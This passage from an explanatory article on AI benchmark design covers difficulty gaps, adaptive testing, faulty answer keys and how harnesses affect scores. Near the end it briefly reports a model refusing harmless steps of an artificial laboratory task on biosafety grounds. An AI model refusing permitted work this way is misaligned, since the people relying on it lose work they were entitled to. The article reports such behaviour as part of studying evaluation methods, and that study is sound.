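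They first rescale the difficulties so that the easiest task in a benchmark is 0 and the hardest is 1. They then calculate a *mismatch distance*, which is how far the tasks would have to move on average to match the spread that the builder wants. If no one has stated a purpose, they compare the benchmark with an even spread:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_{(i)} - \frac{i-\frac{1}{2}}{n}\right|$$

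Here $z_{(i)}$ is the difficulty of the $i$-th easiest task. Take five tasks with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The evenly spaced points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The distances between the two lists are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, so the mismatch, which is their average, is 0.22. The largest gap between neighbouring tasks is 0.7.

The size of the mismatch limits how much the benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. If one model's lead over the other changes by no more than 5 points for each tenth of the difficulty scale, a mismatch of 0.178 can distort the lead by at most 9 points. If the lead on the intended spread is more than 9 points, the benchmark will rank the two models correctly, apart from sampling noise.

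The largest gap also limits how wide an improvement can be and still go undetected. Suppose training improves a model only on tasks within one stretch of the difficulty scale. If that stretch fits inside a gap, the improvement can be missed however many times a tester runs each task. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one task, and enough repeated runs will reveal the improvement.

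| Benchmark | Tasks | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AMC23 (US school mathematics contest) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |
| AIME24 (harder US contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
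| AIME25 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.363 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least a tenth of the scale. In the AIME sets, which researchers often use to track a model's progress during training, the five largest gaps together cover about half of the scale.

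Most of the benchmarks with large gaps are small. If 30 difficulties were spread at random along the scale, the largest gap would average about 0.14, so the gaps in the AIME sets are about what chance would produce at their size. HumanEval is a clearer case of poor coverage, because its largest gap is nearly five times what chance would produce with 164 tasks. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap still counts even if a small benchmark was bound to have one. That is fair, but AIME may just need more tasks.

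### How much a gap matters

A gap in difficulty does not always reduce precision. *Item Information* (Salzberger, 2003) gives the example of a ten-question test with five questions at −0.5 logits and five at 0.5. The total information is 2.35 in the middle of the gap and 2.23 at either cluster, because people in the middle are fairly close to all ten questions, while people at one cluster are further from the other. Gaps cause trouble only when they are wide. With the clusters three logits apart, information dips by about 2% in the middle of the gap. With the clusters six logits apart, information in the middle is about a third of what it is at either cluster.

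The theorem about gaps doesn't contradict this, because it allows for improvements that stop at the edges of a gap. If the one-parameter model that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty were exactly right, no improvement could be that local. Real AI models have uneven skills, so local improvements are possible, but how often they happen is an open question.

### Limits of an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1

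Sun and colleagues give a good argument for an even spread when no one knows where two models differ. Suppose one model is better on average over the whole difficulty scale, but its advantage could lie anywhere on that scale. A benchmark with few tasks in some region will understate the advantage if it lies there. An even spread is the only one that never understates the average advantage.

They also tested the idea on eight mathematics benchmarks. From each one they kept a subset of tasks with nearly evenly spread difficulties, then compared the subset's ranking of the models with the average ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93 on average, while random subsets of the same size gave 0.90. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and three did not improve. An even spread seems a reasonable default, with modest benefits.

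However, "even" depends on the scale. Suppose one builder spaces tasks evenly in logits, with failure rates for a typical model from 5% to 95%, and another spaces them evenly in failure rate over the same range. The first has about a third of the tasks within one logit of the typical model's ability and the second has about half, yet both could say that they favour no level of difficulty. A builder who knows what the benchmark is for doesn't need a neutral default, and Sun and colleagues agree that a known purpose should come first.

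The rescaling is a bigger problem for very hard benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks spread evenly between difficulties of 5 and 8, and the best available model has an ability of 2. After rescaling, the difficulties run from 0 to 1, the mismatch is almost zero and the largest gap is 0.01. By both measures, the benchmark would look better than any of the 25 in the audit, although the best model would solve only about 1.5% of its tasks.

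The audit would probably reject such a benchmark before measuring it. One of its checks averages $4p(1-p)$ over the models, where $p$ is each model's score, and requires at least 0.3. A benchmark on which every model scores below about 8% fails this check. The check is sensible, because difficulty estimates from such data would be poor, but it prevents the audit from assessing the benchmarks that people most often call too hard. To see whether all of a test's difficulties lie above the models' abilities, a builder has to keep the scale in logits and plot the two together.

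### Filling gaps with rewritten tasks

For gaps inside a benchmark's range, Sun and colleagues developed BenchFill, a program that writes new tasks of a chosen difficulty:

1. It finds the largest gap and sets the target at its midpoint.
2. It picks the four existing tasks closest to the target.
3. A language model rewrites each of them four times, with a list of nearby tasks and their difficulties as a guide.
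4. A second model, GPT-5.4, checks that each answer is correct.
5. The models from the original audit attempt the new tasks, which gives each one a difficulty.
6. The best results become the starting point for the next round, for up to eight rounds.

At least three people then check the final task. One original problem asked how many white rooks could stand on an 8×8 chessboard with six black rooks if every rook could attack only rooks of the other colour. BenchFill changed it to a 9×9 board with seven black rooks, which raised the difficulty from 0.864 to 0.886, close to the target of 0.885.

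Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of their three largest gaps by 33% on average. A perfect choice of difficulties would have reduced it by 35%, and rewriting tasks at random with the same number of attempts reduced it by 18%. The chosen tasks missed their target difficulties by 0.005 on average, but the true miss is probably larger. BenchFill picks the closest of up to 128 candidates using difficulty estimates that contain some error, so it tends to choose tasks that look closer to the target than they are.

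The researchers also tested whether the new tasks could reveal an improvement. They trained three models further so that each improved at difficulties around one gap in an AIME set, and ran every task 32 times before and after this training. On the original 30 tasks, the models gained 0.1 to 1.0 points, which could easily be chance. With one BenchFill task added, they gained 2.4 to 3.7 points, and all three gains were statistically significant.

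Because the new task is only one of 31, gains of that size imply that its solve rate rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points in the three cases. In the last case, the model went from never solving the task to always solving it, while its average on the other 30 tasks barely changed. The experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a very narrow improvement, but not that ordinary training produces improvements this narrow. A single task also cannot show whether a model has learned to solve problems of that difficulty or only that problem.

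### Choosing tasks for each model

A builder with a large pool of tasks can give different models different tasks. In *adaptive testing*, a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. dexter's *The information game* (2020) explains that in the one-parameter model, the most informative task is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of ability. Wright and Douglas proposed a version that needs no computer. A student gets a booklet of questions ordered by difficulty, starts wherever seems right, and works up until the questions are too hard or down until they are too easy.

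Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to language models. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models on a public leaderboard. The test starts with the same question for every model. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the question that gives the most information at that level. It stops after a fixed number of questions and reports the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct, which would be misleading because stronger models get harder questions.

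The researchers tried this on six models still in training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. They checked how well the result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark that tests the same ability, and how much the result varied from one saved version to the next.

| Method | Questions per benchmark | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
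| Percentage correct, random questions | 50 | 15.2 places | 19.1 |
| Estimated ability, random questions | 50 | 11.1 places | 15.7 |
| Estimated ability, adaptive questions | 50 | 8.8 places | 6.5 |
| Percentage correct, full benchmark | all | 9.1 places | 23.8 |

Fifty well-chosen questions predicted rank slightly better than the full benchmark, and their results fluctuated much less. Most of the improvement in rank prediction came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, while most of the added stability came from choosing questions adaptively. With 500 questions, the advantage in predicting rank nearly disappeared (8.3 places against 9.1 for random questions), so the method helps most when questions are expensive to run.

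Adaptive testing also delays the ceiling. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model's percentage correct stopped rising in the last 30% of its training, but its estimated ability kept improving because the program gave it harder questions. The method also selects fewer mislabelled questions, because they usually have low discrimination. On MMLU, where earlier work had found wrong answer keys, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

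The saving varies with the model's level. When Hofmann and colleagues let the test stop as soon as the estimate was precise enough, it needed about 20 questions for one model early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Adaptive testing does not solve the problem of a benchmark that is too hard for every model. The program can only choose from the tasks in the pool, so if the easiest is four logits above the model, it has no easier task to give. Adaptive testing also has trouble with stronger models. Questions that none of the 102 models solved all have effectively the same maximum estimated difficulty, so when a stronger model arrives, the program quickly moves to those questions and cannot rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulty estimates regularly with results from newer models.

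### Puzzles with a difficulty setting

A program that generates puzzles can produce as many as a benchmark builder needs at a chosen size, so the builder can add easier or harder ones without waiting for someone to write them. To see how this helps, suppose two models attempt puzzles that are chains of steps, where a single mistake means failure. One model gets each step right 90% of the time and the other 95%.

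| Steps in the chain | Model with 90% per step | Model with 95% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| 13 | 25% | 51% | 26 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 |
| 40 | 1% | 13% | 11 |
| 60 | 0% | 5% | 4 |

Chains of about 13 steps separate these two models best, and on chains of 60 steps both score near zero. If later models get 98% and 99% of steps right, the best length is about 69 steps. A builder who kept the generator could make those longer chains in minutes, along with shorter ones for weaker models.

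The audit by Sun and colleagues includes two sets of logic puzzles that vary in size. In one, the logical deduction puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the solver uses a list of clues to put three, five or seven objects in order. The audit measures how far the models' scores are from the floor and the ceiling, with 1 as the best value. The result was 0.34 for the three-object puzzles, 0.42 for five objects and 0.45 for seven. Guessing alone would get about 33% of the three-object puzzles right, which keeps scores off the floor, so those puzzles were probably too easy for most of the 12 models.

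ZebraLogic, whose 1,000 puzzles come in many sizes, had the smallest maximum gap of the 25 benchmarks. Its difficulty order was also unusually consistent. Sun and colleagues compared pairs of tasks for each model and found that the model did worse on the easier task in only 6% of the comparisons. For the five- and seven-object puzzles, the figure was about 29%, as expected if puzzles of the same size are about equally hard and luck decides much of their order. Varying the puzzle size seems to have given ZebraLogic a real spread of difficulty.

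But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. On one of the mathematics sets described earlier, the number of reasoning steps in a problem's solution had no relation to the problem's difficulty for models. A larger puzzle may also be no harder for a model that can write and run code, since one short program may solve puzzles of any size. A builder should therefore run models on a sample from each setting and use the measured difficulties to decide how many puzzles of each size to include.

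## Checking whether failed tasks are hard, faulty or blocked by the set-up

A model can fail a task because the task is hard, the answer key is wrong, or the software running the test prevents it from succeeding. All three cases appear as the same zero in the results table. An unsolved task has no upper limit on its estimated difficulty, so a question with a wrong key can rank among the hardest questions, which the benchmark's builder values most.

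### Why faults gather at the hard end

Any competent reviewer will notice a wrong answer key for a school arithmetic question. If the question is about an obscure enzyme, perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could spot the mistake, and each might need hours. Writers of such questions are also working near the limit of what they know, so they probably make more mistakes.

Wrong answer labels are common even in simple test data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) covers ten widely used datasets, many of which only involve identifying what a picture shows, and estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong. The researchers trained models on the data, flagged the examples where a model confidently preferred a different label, and had crowd workers check them.

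Filtering questions against models raises the share that are faulty. Builders who want a hard test often write many questions and keep only those that current models get wrong. Suppose they draft 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and the models are marked wrong on 200 of the 1,000. On the 50 faulty questions, the grader marks a correct answer as wrong, so nearly all 50 survive the filter. Faulty questions then make up as much as a quarter of the 200 kept, compared with 5% of the drafts.

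The largest possible faulty share is the error rate among the drafts divided by the share of drafts that the builders keep.

| Share of drafts that models fail | Faulty share if 2% of drafts have wrong keys | Faulty share if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | up to 4% | up to 10% |
| 20% | up to 10% | up to 25% |
| 10% | up to 20% | up to 50% |

Filtering against stronger models removes more of the sound questions and leaves the faulty ones. The true share of faulty questions is usually below these limits, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author and reviewers catch some errors. If reviewers caught half of the 50 faulty questions in the example, 25 of the remaining 175 (14%) would still be faulty.

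Negative discrimination can reveal a wrong answer key, but not for a task that every model fails.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, built by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors tested each question on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. The team logged about 70,000 attempts to write a question, which yielded about 13,000 questions for expert review.

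That is 19% of the attempts, almost the same as in the worked example. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models failed all of those, about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have been faulty. This is only a rough guide, because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question. The reviewers were not well placed to catch the errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

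In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own search agent and human experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how the reader interpreted the question. FutureHouse released the questions that passed as a smaller vetted set.

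One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and the element is predicted to be a solid at room temperature. A chemist could reasonably give a different answer, which the grader would count as a failure of reasoning.

A contradiction in the literature does not prove that an answer key is wrong, since papers contain errors too and some contributors wrote questions from their own laboratory experience. Phan and colleagues added their own check to the paper, which put expert disagreement at about 18% on a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts reviewed each question, and they sometimes produced evidence that others had missed. If one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, Phan and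 colleagues calculate, the rate would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong. Even the lower figure leaves nearly one in five of these questions in doubt.

The most thorough clean-up so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Alibaba. Outside experts checked the problem, the answer and the written reasoning of all 2,500 questions. Leading models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. In-house experts then made the final decisions and passed 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed fixable, two separate teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts approved corrected versions of 1,143. They labelled the remaining 689 uncertain.

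The 668 understates the number of sound questions in the original, because the team was deliberately strict and many repairs touched only the written reasoning behind a correct answer. The change in scores is a better guide to how many questions had faults that mattered. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the cleaned set, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose original problem or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

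That estimate may be too high, because the models' answers were part of the evidence for the repairs. If a repair changes the answer key to match the answer most models give, scores go up whether or not the repair is right.

No model reached 10% when HLE came out in January 2025. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes in scores near zero were weak evidence of progress, because the questions had been deliberately filtered to keep models' scores low. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% that November, and later models have scored higher. Faulty questions make up a larger share of a model's failures as its score rises. If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a model that scores 8% owes 22% of its failures to faulty questions. At a score of 40% the share is a third, and at 72% it is 71%. A model that solved every sound question would score about 80%, and someone who didn't know about the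 faults would conclude that a fifth of the test was still too hard for AI.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Programming benchmarks grade a model's code by running tests on it rather than comparing it with an answer key, and the tests can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each one, the model gets a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after professional developers had screened it for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

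OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems in training, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59%). In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.

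The 59% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI examined only the tasks the model had trouble with in this way. The best published score at the time was about 81%, which leaves about 95 failures. Faulty tasks could therefore account for many of those failures, even though developers had already screened the benchmark once.

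Leaked problems have the opposite effect and raise scores. The projects are public, so the original fixes were probably in the models' training data. OpenAI found that leading models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can use the function name that the tests expect, so it can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

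### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzles can be faulty even when a program generates them and checks the answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle and made each kind larger until the models failed.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, even when the researchers gave them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers concluded that reasoning models collapse once problems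 become complex enough.

Within days, Alex Lawsen posted a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that parts of its mathematics were wrong. But its best objection is correct. The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the Apple team tested such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

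The reply's other main objection is that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, which are the word fragments that make up a model's text. The table is based on an assumed length of about ten tokens per move. It also shows the chance of a perfect answer from a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

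| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

The full list of moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens. Below that limit, a tiny, constant error rate per move makes scores appear to collapse suddenly between 8 and 12 disks, although every move is equally easy. When Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves, they did well on 15 disks.

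The output limit does not explain every failure, though. The Apple team noted that models often failed well below the token limit, and that their reasoning became shorter on the largest puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stretches, so that no single answer was too long, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

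So the river-crossing evidence for a collapse mostly disappears. The remaining, narrower finding is that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, simple procedure, even one they had just read. This weakness matters, especially in a system that has to do long jobs unaided, but it concerns accuracy over many steps and doesn't show a limit on how complex a problem the models could reason about. The Apple team could have used a short search program to find the impossible river crossings before any model tried them.

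### When the harness causes the low score

A *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It sets what the model can remember, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. The harness matters little on a test with short questions. It matters more in ARC-AGI-3, where a model plays unfamiliar games over hundreds of turns without being told the rules, and has to remember what it works out early on until the end.

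OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the benchmark's official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every turn. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest turns. When OpenAI changed the settings so that the model kept its reasoning and replaced old turns with a summary, the model scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

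ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under both arrangements in September 2026. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarizing old turns. The table gives ARC Prize's published results by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so they are not simple solve rates.

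| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, more reasoning effort raises the score by 24 points. Under the Provider Adapter, the model scores near the maximum at every effort level. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The games and the model were the same, so the harness alone determined whether the test could distinguish between effort levels.

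Headlines compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. Constantin points out that these scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Which change makes the difference?

OpenAI changed two settings at once, so its result can't show how much each one mattered. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tried to separate their effects. He began with an artificial task in which an agent sees a fact, works through some routine steps, and then must choose the action that matches the fact from ten options. By then, the harness has dropped the turn containing the fact. When OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15 of 200, about what guessing would give. Anthropic's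 Claude Haiku 5.5 also succeeded in all 200 episodes with lookups, but in none of the 200 without them, because it declined to guess.

ARC-AGI-3 games never display their rules, so a player who has worked one out can't easily look it up again. Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, changing one component of the harness at a time.

| What happens to old turns | Prompt invites the model to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
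|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36 |
| Summarized (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 72 |

Most of the improvement here comes from summarizing old turns instead of dropping them, without any of the private reasoning. The gain from adding the private reasoning is less certain, because Lencevicius counted only one run per game in each arrangement. On one game, the Standard harness scored 58 in one run and 18 in another. Replacing that game's run in the average of 36 with an earlier one would raise the average to 50 and cut the apparent value of the private reasoning by more than a third. He also chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to differ widely.

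The study also found other failures caused by the set-up. Three runs ended because the model used all 8,192 of its allowed tokens on reasoning, leaving none for the summary the harness required. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused a few steps of the artificial task on biological safety grounds, apparently because some episodes were set in a laboratory that stores samples. The grader counted those refusals as failures.

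Small changes in wording can also affect scores. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested two versions of an agent that differed in a single instruction. The new instruction encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a simple script then told it to carry on. This raised average ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort level, but the agent also used more tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

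### The case for a standard harness

The ARC Prize Foundation has good reasons for limiting what a harness can do. It wants to test how a model handles a kind of problem nobody prepared it for, and a clever harness can contain much of the solution. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then ran those harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The harness contained strategies that helped on some games but not on the rest.

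The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human solutions, so a high score on those games can mean very little. The Strands Agents team, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The team seems to have used the 25 public games, so the result shows that the model can play these games with help, but not how much of that help was specific to them.

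Using the same harness for every model also makes comparisons between companies easier to interpret, because if each company used its own tools, a difference in scores could come from the tools. But a shared harness can favour a model that happens to be designed for its conditions. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions few of their users will encounter.

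The Standard harness also seems at odds with ARC Prize's stated aim, in its testing policy, of trying to give people and AI systems the same procedure. People who played the games remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The prompt did invite models to carry notes forward, so a low score under this harness shows that a model plays badly with only its notes to go on, but it is weak evidence about how well the model can work out the rules of a game.

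Chollet mostly accepted OpenAI's objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, each labelled with its harness. This seems right for any benchmark with long tasks, since a score is ambiguous without its harness and neither harness suits every purpose.

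### What to check when nobody solves a task

When every model fails a task, a builder can check whether the task is faulty or blocked by the set-up before concluding that it is hard, starting with the checks that need no further model runs.

1. **Have someone solve it without seeing the key.** If the solver's answer differs from the key, a second expert should look at both. Zhai and colleagues' habit of collecting several model answers is a cheap way to decide which tasks an expert should see first. If strong models keep giving the same answer and it isn't the one in the key, the key deserves suspicion. The models' agreement shouldn't settle the matter, because they can share a mistake.

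2. **Run a known solution through the grader.** This catches impossible puzzles and broken tests, and it is how Turkel and colleagues knew that their unsolved game-building tasks were possible. The ARC Prize Foundation replays recorded wins and losses to confirm that its games respond in the same way every time. A reference solution will always use the function names that its own tests expect, however, so it would not have revealed the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified. For that, the builder needs a correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the original.

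3. **Try a second harness.** It should give the model a longer memory, more time and a larger output allowance, and it shouldn't contain hints about the task. If the model now succeeds, the first harness was blocking it. If it still fails, that is better evidence of difficulty, though a third harness might still change the result.

4. **Read the transcripts.** A quick count of runs that ended in a time-out, a refusal or a cut-off answer costs almost nothing and can come earlier. Reading how a model reasoned takes much longer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 game replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored below 0.5%. OpenAI's engineers followed its example with GPT-5.6 Sol and also saw a model that seemed confused and slow. Only when they looked at what the model could remember did they trace much of the confusion to the harness. A transcript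 shows what went wrong more reliably than why, so it is most useful next to a transcript of the same task under a different harness.

Doing all of this for hundreds of unsolved tasks may be impractical, but a random sample is often enough. If 20 randomly chosen tasks are all sound, the share of faulty or blocked tasks among the rest is probably below 14%. With 60, it is probably below 5%. If several of the first 20 are faulty, the builder should check every unsolved task before treating any of them as hard.

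## Getting a signal when nearly every task fails

Even when the tasks are sound and the harness is fair, a score of zero is hard to interpret. A model that fails all 100 tasks may be unable to do any task of that kind, or it may solve 2% of them in the long run and have been unlucky. A short calculation gives the highest solve rate that still fits the result. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of failing $n$ tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

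$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the *rule of three*. After 0 out of 100, the true solve rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 0 out of 50, as high as 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

The rule assumes that the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool. If a builder kept only tasks that a certain model had failed, that model was certain to score zero, and the rule gives no limit on its solve rate for tasks of that kind in general.

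When nearly every task fails, a developer who doubled a model's solve rate would probably see no convincing sign of it. On a test of 50 tasks, a model that solves 1% of such tasks on average will score zero about 60% of the time, and a model that solves 2% will score zero about 36% of the time. If both take the test, the better one finishes ahead only 47% of the time, they tie 35% of the time, and the worse one finishes ahead 18% of the time.

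### Repeating the attempts

The simplest remedy is to run every task many times. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). With 40 attempts at each of the 50 tasks, the two models would average about 20 and 40 successes, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors.

Running 50 tasks 40 times each gives a precise estimate of how a model does on those 50, but adds no evidence about similar tasks that the builder left out.

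Repeated attempts can also show whether a model's successes are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two models both average 1% on the 50 tasks. The first has a 1% chance of solving each task, while the second has a 50% chance on one task and no chance on the rest. After one attempt at each task, each model will probably have solved either one task or none. After 100 attempts at each, the first model will have solved about 32 tasks at least once, and the second will have solved one.

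The result depends heavily on how the tester counts repeated attempts. For example, ZeroBench (2025), a set of 100 difficult questions about images, was designed so that leading models would score zero, according to EvalScope, a software library for testing models. They did score zero under *greedy decoding*, in which a model always writes the most probable next piece of text. A model that would answer correctly in 20% of varied attempts can fail every time under greedy decoding, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

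Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests from the UK government, therefore asks each ZeroBench question five times by default. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 67% chance of getting a question right at least once in five attempts, but it gets all five right on only about one question in 3,000. According to EvalScope, no model answered any question correctly all five times, though a model can fall short of that level of reliability and still often find the answer.

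Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds works only where lucky guesses are rare. On a four-choice question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. For a fair comparison, two models also need the same number of attempts.

Repeated attempts cost little on short questions but become expensive on long tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution on a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses to test hacking ability. A hundred attempts at that price would cost about $43,000 and measure performance on only one task.

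### Splitting questions into parts

A builder can also divide a hard question into easier ones. ZeroBench includes a separate set of sub-questions, each covering part of the work a main question requires.

This works because a modest chance of getting each part right becomes a tiny chance of getting them all right. Suppose a model must get all three parts of a main question right to solve it. A model that gets each part right 20% of the time solves 0.8% of the main questions ($0.2^3$). If it improves to 40% per part, it solves 6.4%. On 100 main questions, the expected number solved rises from about one to about six. On their 300 parts, the expected number correct rises from 60 to 120, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

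LLM Stats' *ZEROBench-Sub*, a page that collects published scores, lists a best result of 36.2% on the sub-questions, which is well above zero and leaves plenty of room for improvement. If the parts of a three-part question were independent, a model at that level would solve about 5% of such questions. But the page lists only five models, so 36.2% is weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do. Two Alibaba models, one much larger than the other, tie for first place, so even the sub-questions did not separate those two.

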